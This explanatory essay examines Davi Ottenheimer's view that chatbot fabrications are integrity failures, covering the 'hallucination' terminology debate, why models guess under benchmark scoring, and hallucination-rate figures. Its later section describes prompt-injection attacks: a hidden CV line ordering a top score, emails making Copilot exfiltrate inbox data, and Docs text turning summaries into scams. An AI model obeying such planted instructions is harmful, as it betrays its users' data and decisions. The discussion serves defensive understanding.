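# Davi Ottenheimer on the Unreliability of Large Language Models

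## Who is Davi Ottenheimer, and what does he mean by integrity?

Davi Ottenheimer is a computer security practitioner and the author of the blog flyingpenguin. He is known in the debate over artificial intelligence for treating a chatbot's false answers as a breach of integrity. In computer security, integrity means that data and processing are correct, complete and not improperly changed. His argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs trained on text that run ChatGPT and similar products. He developed the idea of integrity behind this argument partly in essays with Bruce Schneier, a widely read security technologist.

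### Career and interests

According to its motto, the blog is about "the poetry of information security, since 1995". In *Update*, from December 2001, Ottenheimer told readers that a site that updated itself had replaced years of hand-coded pages. He files posts under security, history, poetry, energy, food and sailing, and in mid-November 2026 he was posting almost daily.

He has spent his career in corporate security. According to IANS's profile *Davi Ottenheimer*, he worked at Yahoo, MongoDB and the storage company EMC, co-wrote a 2012 book on securing virtual machines, and holds a master's degree in international history from the London School of Economics. He was also formerly a qualified assessor for the payment card industry and audited companies against the card networks' security rules. The remedies he now wants for AI, breach reports and fines, resemble those used in that industry.

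In early 2020, Basic Thinking reported, he joined Inrupt, where he became VP of Trust and Digital Ethics. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, co-founded Inrupt to build products on Solid, an open protocol he created. Solid lets people keep their data in personal stores, or "pods", and decide who may read or change it. It is unclear whether Ottenheimer still works there. Inrupt's *Press & events* page lists him in the post, but another version of the IANS profile, apparently the newer one, does not mention Inrupt. It lists him as founder of Ottenheimer GmbH, which helps organisations prepare for quantum computers that could break current encryption.

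He did hold the post when the first of his two essays with Schneier on data integrity came out in March 2025, and Schneier was Inrupt's Chief of Security Architecture. The essays recommend Solid by name, so both men had a commercial interest in the remedy. In *Data Integrity* (2025), published a month later, Inrupt matched the first essay's four safeguards one for one to its own product, Agentic Wallets. In *Paul's Security Weekly #753*, a post on his own blog, Ottenheimer also proposed Solid as the solution to public worry about AI fakes.

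His newer stake is Wirken, his open-source gateway for AI agents, which are AI programs that act on a person's behalf. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates Wirken's code to March 2026. The gateway limits what an agent can access and keeps a signed log of everything the agent does. These interests don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to check whether his remedies fit the problem, and they fit it only loosely.

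### How an LLM writes, and what security is supposed to protect

An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a lower one because of patterns in the text it trained on. No developer wrote a rule about Australia. Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026) that this distinguishes such systems from conventional software, whose developers specify its behaviour in explicit instructions.

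True statements are often the more likely ones for a model to produce, and developers train models further to make them so. But predicting the next word doesn't include checking facts. If a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, it does so by the same arithmetic that produces "Canberra" and in equally confident prose. Companies can add checks, such as a web search or a second model that reviews the draft. Without them, nothing in the program distinguishes a fabricated output (a false statement presented as fact) from any other text.

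Security courses teach three goals, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each can fail without an attacker. Confidentiality fails when a clinic emails one patient's test results to another. Availability fails when a bank's app goes down on payday. Integrity fails when a pharmacy's computer adds a zero to a dose.

### The essays with Schneier

Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, lists three pieces that he and Ottenheimer published together in 2025. One, for Inrupt's blog, is about digital identity. The other two set out the idea of integrity. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in March, with Schneier as first author, and *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* appeared in *IEEE Spectrum* in August, with Ottenheimer as first author.

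In the *Communications* essay they deliberately define integrity broadly, as covering the accuracy, completeness and quality of data from collection through every later change of format. Stopping people from modifying data is only "the security angle". By this definition, the undo button and restarting a computer are both integrity measures. For AI they ask for accurate data, processing that preserves its meaning, reliable results, and a way for people to correct the system when it is wrong. They compare an AI system to a scientific instrument, which needs to be calibrated against the world before anyone should trust its readings.

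They also distinguish the levels at which an AI system can lose integrity. Training data may be corrupt or biased, changes in the environment can spoil a model that used to work, and people may be unable to verify what the AI has generated. Most importantly for LLMs, they write that the model's own mathematics and training can create integrity problems "even with clean data". Fabricated output fits that description, although neither essay discusses a chatbot that invents a fact.

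They place the definition within a short history of the web in three eras. In the 1990s, the era of Web 1.0, organisations rushed to put their material online, and availability was the priority. Web 2.0 brought e-commerce, social media and large amounts of personal data, so attention moved to confidentiality. Web 3.0, their name for a decentralised web full of AI agents, will depend on integrity. This is plausible as a claim about emphasis but too neat as history. In the *Spectrum* essay they call integrity "a new idea" and then illustrate it with checksums, small values calculated from a file to show whether it has changed. Many such methods go back to the 1960s and 1970s, as SC Media noted in *RSAC 2026* (2026), its report of a talk by Schneier. The third era is also a forecast by two people whose employer was selling products for it.

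The *Spectrum* essay first defines integrity more narrowly, to mean that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that people can verify every transformation of it. The next sentence widens this to information that is "accurate, unaltered, and consistent". Ottenheimer and Schneier then divide integrity into four kinds.

| Kind | What it requires | Their example of failure | Safeguards they propose |
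|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Data entering the system is sound and authentic | One mistaken command set off Facebook's global outage in 2021 | Authenticated sources, signed sensor data, several input channels to compare |
| Processing | The system turns inputs into outputs correctly | A control-room process failed to refresh in the 2003 US–Canada blackout, which affected 55 million people | Formal verification of algorithms, cryptographic protection of models, monitoring |
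| Storage | Information stays correct while at rest or in transit | A corrupt database file made the Federal Aviation Administration halt all US departures in 2023 | Cryptography that exposes any change, distributed storage, backups |
| Contextual | Information flows only where the people concerned would expect | A smart speaker uses family conversations to build advertising profiles | Governance policies, limits on purpose, enforced restrictions on data flows |

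Contextual integrity differs from the other kinds because it concerns privacy, and it can fail even when the speaker's recordings are accurate and unaltered. The term comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who uses it for a theory of privacy. A sidebar of ten historical failures stretches the categories further. Ottenheimer and Schneier classify a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations as a failure of storage integrity, though most security staff would call it a loss of confidentiality. They put prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should only read, under input integrity.

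The remedies are more conventional than the definition. The *Communications* essay lists four areas for control: fine-grained rules on who may see or change data, authentication at every step, ownership that lets people see how others use their data, and common standards for access. The *Spectrum* essay adds digital signatures, decentralised identifiers, mathematical proof that critical components work, separation between training data and outputs, continuous monitoring, and certification.

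Most of these controls establish where data came from, who handled it and whether it has changed since. They help a reader trace a claim to a signed source and check it. But an LLM can read authentic data, with full permission, over a standard interface, and still write a false sentence about it. Formal verification doesn't prevent this, because a proof needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, and nobody has one for "answers every question truthfully". Ottenheimer and Schneier's claim that the tools for building systems with integrity "already exist" is largely fair for protection against tampering, but not for accuracy, which their own definition includes.

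### Does the word cover a model that works as built and is still wrong?

In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), which he wrote alone, Schneier distinguishes two senses of "integrity" that the joint essays tend to conflate. In the narrow sense, according to the extract on Schneier on Security, integrity means that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit. In the broad sense, it means that data is correct from collection to deletion, and honest mistakes count as failures along with attacks.

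Banerjee and Aarne apply a narrow sense of integrity to AI, in which a system has integrity if it is free of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They worry about spies who poison training data, or insiders who plant a hidden trigger. They agree with Ottenheimer and Schneier that integrity gets too little attention, but they mean something different by the word. If a company trains a model carefully, nobody interferes with it, and it tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model still has integrity by the narrow definition.

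Ottenheimer's own software illustrates the same point. He explains in flyingpenguin's *Wirken 0.7.4 Agentic Switchboard Released* that Wirken logs every model request and response. It links the log entries in a chain of hashes, which are short codes calculated from the contents, and signs the chain after every turn. Anyone can later replay the log to confirm that no one has modified, deleted or reordered an entry. If Wirken logged the Sydney answer, the log would still pass this check. It would prove that the model gave the answer, which could matter a great deal in a lawsuit, but not that the answer was correct.

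In the broad sense, the answer is an integrity failure, and there are good precedents for calling it one. The *Spectrum* sidebar includes the Ariane 5 rocket of 1996, whose software failed when converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits, and the Mars Climate Orbiter of 1999, which burned up because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds while another used newton-seconds. Nobody tampered with either spacecraft, and the code ran as written but produced the wrong result.

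In both cases, though, engineers could say exactly what the right output would have been. "Correct" processing requires a standard of correctness, and for an LLM there are two candidates. "Sydney" may be a perfectly good output if the model's job is to continue text in a probable way, but it is an error if the job is to answer the question. Which job the model has depends on what the company offered and what the user could reasonably expect, not on the mathematics. Calling a fabricated output an integrity breach therefore involves a judgment about what the seller owes the buyer. Ottenheimer and Schneier don't make this point explicitly.

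Ottenheimer's later argument relies throughout on the broad sense of integrity. In his solo writing, he treats ChatGPT's false answers as breaches of integrity and wants companies to report such breaches and pay fines for them. If integrity meant only "unaltered", a model that invented a court case would not have breached it, and its maker would have no breach to report.

The best argument for the broad sense is consistency. It would be strange to require an attacker for a loss of integrity when security people have never required one for a loss of confidentiality or availability. A misdirected email breaches confidentiality, and a digger that cuts a cable causes a loss of availability.

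Still, calling every error a security failure hides the difference between random mistakes and deliberate attacks, which call for different defences. Much of security is the study of opponents who adapt. Asking a model the same question five times and taking the majority answer may catch a random slip, but it does little against someone who has planted the same falsehood in every source the model reads. The broadest reading would also make a service that gives a billion answers a day, 99.9% of them right, responsible for a million integrity breaches daily. These would range from wrong birthdays to wrong doses, and no security team or regulator could handle them one by one.

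Schneier has since suggested a way to decide which integrity failures count as security failures. SC Media reported that at the RSA security conference in March 2026 he discussed CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. He said it was an integrity failure even though there was no malicious actor, and he thought that integrity failures which "cause widespread harm are indeed security failures". Under this test, an error can be an integrity failure without always being a security failure. The test works well for CrowdStrike, where one fault did all the damage at once. Fabricated outputs harm one patient or one law firm at a time, and his remark leaves open whether many small harms from the same model add up to widespread harm.

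## Why does he object to the word "hallucination"?

Ottenheimer dislikes the word "hallucination", the common term for a fabricated output, and usually writes that ChatGPT "lies". He makes the case in two blog posts from around 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Both are mainly attacks on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### Bear spray and seat belts

In flyingpenguin's *ChatGPT Keeps Lying to Me. Just Like Sam Altman*, Ottenheimer describes asking ChatGPT for a list of deaths caused by robots. It answered that a robot at Amazon had hit a can of bear spray and the leaking gas had killed a worker. No such death occurred. When he told ChatGPT to try again, he got a longer version of the same story, with a "callous" robot, people who failed to notice the death, and a call for better bear spray packaging. He adds that even if the story were true, a leaking can would hardly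 count as a killing by a robot.

The post is undated. It appears in flyingpenguin's archive directly above a post for the D-Day anniversary on June 6 and another about Tesla written in 2023, so Ottenheimer probably published it in June 2023 or soon after.

ChatGPT seems to have reproduced a real accident and added a death to fit the question. In December 2018, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, but nobody died. Ottenheimer's remark that the answer was nowhere close to true is therefore a little strong, although the one detail he needed was false.

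He sees the episode as a lie told to please him. He writes that the machine says things "it knows are not true", and he sees the same habit in Altman, who had described himself both as "super optimistic" and as a "prepper" with supplies for an apocalypse. He ends the post with a call to treat such answers as integrity breaches, in the broad sense, and to fine companies for them.

The other post, flyingpenguin's *Altman’s OpenAI and WorldCoin Might Just Be Lying to Everyone on Purpose*, is also undated, but it quotes reports that Worldcoin, Altman's iris-scanning project, had ignored an order to stop scanning people in Kenya, a story that broke in August 2023. Ottenheimer writes that ChatGPT has tried to persuade users that the US Supreme Court banned seat belts in the 1980s, and that it cited major cases that do not exist. He thinks the product has got worse, based on his work with law firms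 investigating fraud on chat platforms, but he gives no counts. He reports that when he tells ChatGPT to stop lying, it offers to stop trying to be factual. He compares ChatGPT to a waiter who takes back a dirty bowl of soup and returns with a clean bowl of soapy water.

This post also has his clearest statement about the word. He hates calling these answers hallucinations because the software doesn't understand reality or context, so everything it produces is a hallucination and nothing is trustworthy. Yet he ends by accusing "these companies" of "peddling intentional hallucinations" to placate the public.

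The two posts don't fit together well, because a program that understands nothing can't say things it knows to be untrue. The phrase "intentional hallucinations" makes most sense if the intention belongs to the company, where people know that the software produces text without regard to truth and sell it as a source of answers. That is an interpretation, because Ottenheimer sometimes blames the program and sometimes its makers, without distinguishing between the two.

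His stated reason also applies too broadly. If every output is a hallucination, then when a user asks for Australia's capital, the correct answer "Canberra" is as much a hallucination as "Sydney", and the word no longer distinguishes the answers that hurt people from the rest. A scheme for reporting integrity breaches would need that distinction, since no company can report every sentence its product writes.

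### The case against the word

He could make a better argument, parts of which other critics have already made. It starts from what the word means in medicine. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay describes a hallucination as an abnormal conscious experience that arises from a defect, for instance in perception. A hallucination happens to someone without anyone planning it, so using the word for a chatbot's false answer makes a fault in a product look like a misfortune that no one caused. The seller seems to be coping with the problem like everyone else, even though it built the product, tested it and decided to release it.

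*Anthropomorphization Cedes Ground to Artificial Intelligence & LLM Ballyhoo* (2025), an essay on ebb.org, says the word turns programmers into doctors who heal sick programs. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes the point about blame in its title. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* adds a practical problem: borrowing a term from psychology for a technical flaw slows the work of fixing it. Ottenheimer doesn't spell out these arguments, but his complaint that OpenAI promises accuracy "without accountability" suggests a similar concern.

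A researcher could test how much the word affects people's judgments by giving two groups the same story about an invented court case, calling it a hallucination for one group and a false statement for the other, and asking both who should pay. Without such evidence, there is some reason to doubt that the effect is large. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word throughout *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, noting in passing that it "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", and they trace the problem to the way developers train and test models. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, so the word evidently did not stop them from looking for a cause in their own industry.

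Another complaint, that people often misapply "hallucination", may matter more in practice. Mike Caulfield, who teaches methods of checking online claims, made this observation, and Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, endorsed it. If the word comes to cover any answer that someone thinks is wrong, readers will learn little from it about what went wrong or who could have prevented it.

### Confabulation, bullshit, guess, lie

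Critics have proposed several replacements. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read in AI circles, argues for "confabulation", the term for filling a gap in memory with an invented account, as some patients with memory disorders do. The commenter quotes the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying". The term fits an LLM better than "hallucination" does, because the failure lies in producing an account, not in seeing or hearing. But it still compares the model to a patient, and a company could use it just as easily to avoid blame. Von Csefalvay calls it "just as bad".

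"Bullshit", the word Scientific American chose, comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog on academic publishing, explains that a liar knows a statement is false and makes it anyway to deceive, while a bullshitter cares only about persuading or flattering the listener. Ottenheimer describes ChatGPT in nearly the same way, writing that it "aims only to please" and never to be right. By his own account of how the software works, "bullshit" would be more accurate than the insult he chose.

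The linguist Emily M. Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie suggest the term "undesirable output", according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*. They had criticised human-like descriptions of AI in an op-ed in January 2026. Their term doesn't imply that the model has a mind, but it is very broad, because it also covers rude answers and true ones that the user didn't want to hear. Kalai and colleagues keep "hallucination" as their main term but describe the behaviour behind it as "guessing". That word is still a human one, but it has a definite meaning. The model gave a specific answer when it had little basis for one, which a tester can measure.

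The main objection to Ottenheimer's preferred word, "lie", is that it repeats the mistake he complains of. If a lie requires knowledge and intent, then saying that ChatGPT lies attributes a mind to it, and a more calculating one than a hallucinating patient has. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the US privacy group EPIC, objects to headlines about AI models that "lie, cheat and plot murder" for this reason. The ebb.org essay goes further, calling hostile comparisons with humans more dangerous than flattering ones because readers don't notice that the critic has conceded the main point.

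Many false answers involve no deceit. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, uses the case to define a kind of misinformation that comes from systems with no intent to deceive and no understanding of accuracy.

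Willison's *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* offers the best defence of the word "lie". He agrees that the models are "fancy matrix arithmetic" with no intentions. But decades of science fiction have taught people to expect computers never to be wrong, and he thinks the "visceral clarity" of the warning is worth the inaccuracy. That is reasonable in advice to users. Ottenheimer, however, uses the word as an accusation, which requires someone who knew about the falsehoods. Only the people who build and sell chatbots could fit that description. Whether the charge is right depends on what causes fabrication and how much control they have over it.

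### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give the clearest account of the cause. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. A test for this task mixes true statements and random false ones in equal parts. Any language model can take the test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's rate of errors when writing then obeys

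error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of false ones. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model cannot tell right dates from wrong ones, it misclassifies close to half of them, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

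Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. This supports the remark in Ottenheimer and Schneier's *Communications* essay that integrity problems can arise "even with clean data". It doesn't support the word "intentional", because the errors can appear without anyone wanting them.

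The errors are not inevitable in a finished product, however. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never fabricate anything. In a second stage of training, developers can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help the score, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday. Students guess for the same reason on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

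They propose to tell the model a confidence threshold, t, and to take off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with zero for abstaining. A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0, errors cost nothing and guessing always pays.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each answers 60 correctly and has a 30% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The first model abstains on those 40, while the second guesses and gets 12 right and 28 wrong. Under the usual scoring, the second model wins 72 to 60. With t set at 0.75, each error subtracts three points, so the second model drops to 72 − 84 = −12 while the first still has 60.

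Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring, which they call a problem for the whole field, and want the main benchmarks changed. That is convenient for OpenAI, because no single company controls the leaderboards. But each company decides how hard to pursue a high ranking, and after September 2025 none could claim to be unaware of the incentive.

Their paper also complicates Ottenheimer's claim that the software has no grasp of what is true. It cites earlier research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. A model may therefore give an answer even when its internal activity indicates that the answer is doubtful. This is far from lying, but developers may be able to use that activity to identify doubtful answers.

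### How much do the makers control?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly by asking models factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate shows how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false.

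The rates the firm reported in autumn 2026 vary enormously. The effort setting in the table controls how much computation a model may use for an answer.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Reported in | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | September 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
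| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | October 2026 | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is wrong on about 17 of every 100 questions, despite its 50% rate. That estimate combines the rate with the firm's net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which implies about 65 right answers and 17 partial answers or abstentions per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, with roughly 59 right answers and 5 wrong. Carbon makes far fewer errors but also gives fewer right answers, because it either knows less or says less.

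These numbers support Ottenheimer's view. Companies released all six models within months of one another, so a high rate of guessing can't be a fixed property of the technology. The change within OpenAI is even stronger evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI could evidently reduce guessing a good deal without making its model less knowledgeable. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that guessing increased again, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

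But a low rate can come with fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, the third of which is 46. It therefore can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. Some customers would rather have a model that attempts more and errs more, such as when they are brainstorming or can check the answer in seconds, but a hospital pharmacist probably would not. Companies choose this tradeoff, at least roughly, and are responsible for their choice.

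The evidence better supports describing such a choice as tolerating known hallucinations than as producing "intentional hallucinations". Artificial Analysis tests finished models and doesn't investigate why a developer left the hallucination rate where it is, which might be preference, cost or a failed attempt to lower it. Its figures also come from 2026, so they can't show that OpenAI had a cheap fix in 2023 and declined to use it, which is closer to what Ottenheimer alleged then.

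### Is fabrication the opposite of intelligence?

In the bear-spray post, Ottenheimer also asks how anyone can call such a product AI, and calls it the "opposite of intelligence". This was fair enough as a gibe at ChatGPT in 2023. But the record of AI systems as of 2026 is strong evidence against inferring that a system has no intelligence from the fact that it makes things up.

GPT-6 Astra, which guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, is the obvious test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. Live Science reported that in the same month, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that OpenAI published the solution after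 it was checked by computer. A system that can do this is intelligent in any ordinary sense of the word.

Mathematics is full of structure that a model can learn, whereas a record of who died where in warehouse accidents is more like a list of birthdays, with little pattern to learn. Mathematics also has proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. If an agent invents a theorem to fill a gap, the checker rejects the proof, and the agent loses some computing time but can try again. ChatGPT had no such checker when it invented a dead Amazon worker, so Ottenheimer had to check the claim himself.

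## Is prompt injection the same kind of failure?

ChatGPT invented a dead Amazon worker without anyone trying to make it do so. In prompt injection, someone deliberately tries to change a model's output by placing instructions in text that the model should read but not follow. Either failure can leave a person relying on bad output.

### One stream of text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. Suppose an applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the model to give the CV the top score. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

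This can happen because the recruiter's request, the job requirements and the CV all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the arithmetic gives the recruiter's words authority over the applicant's. Developers insert special markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give some parts priority. But a model learns to follow those markers as a matter of probability, just as it learns that Canberra is a capital, so it usually gives the right parts priority but is not guaranteed to.

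Databases once had a similar problem. Programs query them in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by inserting a visitor's text directly into a command. If that text contains a quotation mark followed by another command, the database may run the visitor's command. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old. The NCSC explains that one harmless-looking field on a web page can expose an entire database.

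Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends a command with a placeholder in it, such as `SELECT score FROM applicants WHERE name = ?`, and the database parses it. The program sends the name separately, and the database treats it as a name whatever it contains, because the command's meaning is already fixed. An LLM has no equivalent step that fixes the meaning of the recruiter's instructions so that the CV cannot affect it.

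The security researcher Johann Rehberger also points out in *Trust No AI* (2024) that developers can follow precise guidance to prevent SQL injection, while prompt injection has no deterministic fix. The security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and Willison named it that September.

Schneier reached a gloomier conclusion in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay he wrote with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and without Ottenheimer. They borrow a model of decision-making from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, in which a fighter pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. An AI agent runs through a similar loop, but some of what it observes comes from its adversaries. Schneier and Raghavan think prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's LLMs because no mechanism exists to mark a token's privileges. Attackers can copy the delimiters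 that developers use to fence off untrusted text, and can claim priority when developers rank instructions. If developers add a second model to screen the first, attackers can target that too.

The point about delimiters is too quick, since a company can reserve markers that outsiders can't type. The other two points hold up better. The essay also fits badly with one that Schneier and Ottenheimer published in August 2025, in which they wrote that the tools for building systems with integrity already existed. In October, Schneier and Raghavan asked "whether the architecture permits integrity at all".

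### What Ottenheimer has written about it

Ottenheimer mentions prompt injection in flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare Agents Week*, an undated post about AI agents, but only by quoting Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare lists it among the risks of deploying agents, along with data theft, unauthorised access and opaque use of tools. Ottenheimer comments that heads of security feel great pressure to approve agents but can't, "because a security model doesn't exist yet". His main target is OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, which he criticises for putting every messaging channel behind a single key that never changes, and he proposes his own gateway, Wirken, as the solution.

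Ottenheimer compares an agent to a chef who has the keys to the whole office building. The owner should know which chef is inside, who sent them and what they may touch, and should have a record of everything they did. This is a good account of identity and permission, but prompt injection fits it awkwardly, because there the right chef, with the right keys, follows a note that a stranger slipped in among the recipes.

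The post does not specify what kind of failure prompt injection is. In the *Spectrum* sidebar, Ottenheimer and Schneier classify it under input integrity. Any finer classification is an inference from the essays' categories, not Ottenheimer's own statement.

### Which kind of integrity fails?

Input integrity is a natural label for prompt injection, because the hostile text enters with the data. But the safeguards that the *Spectrum* essay proposes for inputs would mostly miss the doctored CV, because it comes from the applicant and nobody altered it on its way to the recruiter. The applicant could even give it a valid digital signature.

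The case for calling prompt injection a processing failure is at least as good. The recruiter asked the system to judge the CV, and it followed instructions in the CV instead. The sidebar's entry on Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, supports this reading. Tay would echo anything offensive if a user began with "repeat after me". Ottenheimer and Schneier class this as a processing failure, although there too outsiders supplied the text and the software wrongly followed the instructions in it. That classification is hard to reconcile with their entry on prompt injection.

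Contextual integrity matters when the model can access private information. If an email assistant reads a hostile message and forwards its owner's correspondence to a stranger, the information has gone somewhere the owner would not expect. This can also happen without an attacker. In August 2026 Schneier drew attention to *CIMemories*, a test that gives models invented user profiles with more than 100 personal details each, then sets tasks for which some details are necessary and others are inappropriate to share. As the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, the share of details that GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrongly disclosed rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. It reached 25.1% when the testers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs.

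Rehberger had already sorted prompt injection in a simpler way, by the three classic security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. His December 2024 paper is an early mapping of this kind and draws on flaws he and others had found in real products. In a confidentiality case, a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot gather data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which sent the data to the attacker if the user clicked. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. For integrity, he showed that hidden instructions in a Google Docs file could turn the AI's summary into a scam message with a phone number to call. He had reported this to Google in June 2023, and it was still unresolved when he wrote the paper. For availability, text in an email could make Copilot refuse to summarise the email. He still used the three goals for attacks on agents in *Agentic Problems and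 the Rise of Zombie AIs* (2026).

His scheme sorts attacks by the damage they do, while the *Spectrum* categories are meant to identify the part of the system that failed. His is easier to apply. A leak of private emails is easy to recognize, but whether the input or the processing was at fault in the CV case depends on what one thinks the model should have been able to ignore.

### The same wrong score, with and without an attacker

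The recruiter could also get a bad score from a CV with no hidden line, because the model might fabricate a degree that the CV doesn't list. The two failures look identical on the screen, and each causes harm when a person or another program acts on the score without checking it.

Rehberger discusses hallucination and injection together, under loss of integrity. He found that vendors had settled on one response to untrustworthy output, a notice that AI makes mistakes. The notice offers little protection against either failure, and it misleads users about injection. "Mistakes" suggests errors that affect everyone alike, but here an applicant chose the error and benefits from it.

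The remedies for the two failures hardly overlap. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces fabrication, but a model that reads the hidden line correctly and is sure of its meaning may still obey it. As Schneier and Raghavan write, "fixing AI hallucination is insufficient". A perfect way to separate instructions from data also wouldn't stop models from guessing at facts they don't know, such as birthdays.

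An adversary also changes what an error rate means. If a model fabricates at random in 1% of its answers, a person who asks one question runs a 1% risk. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Real attackers may do better, since they can learn from each failure. This is why Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. A developer's attack success rate is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports the number of attempts and whether the attackers could adapt between them.

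The broad idea of integrity covers both accidental errors and planted instructions. In August 2025, Schneier described on his blog an LLM that changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving code from one file to another, which sent the program into an infinite loop and crashed it. He called this a failure of processing integrity and linked to Ottenheimer's comments on it.

### Is this ordinary security?

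There is a good case that prompt injection is the same kind of failure. Quarkslab's *Agentic AI* treats attacks on agents as a revival of the "confused deputy", an old flaw in which someone with few privileges manipulates a component that has more. The usual remedy is to limit the component's privileges. NCC Group's *Securing Agentic AI* recommends that an agent lose access to powerful tools once it has been exposed to untrusted input. Willison considers agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. He argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send information out is generally the easiest to remove. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025) discusses in *Prompt injection*, extends the idea to agents that can change things as well as leak them.

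Ottenheimer's gateway belongs to this tradition, and its documentation is franker than his blog. gebruder's *Wirken*, published under the project's GitHub account, assumes that any agent can start acting against its owner, either because of an injected instruction or through drift over a long session. Passwords and keys never reach the model. Shell commands run in a sealed container with no network connection by default, and destructive actions always need a person's approval. According to the documentation, this design limits the damage from a compromised agent but "does not make compromise impossible". Wirken also scans incoming messages for signs of injection, but it flags suspicious ones without blocking them.

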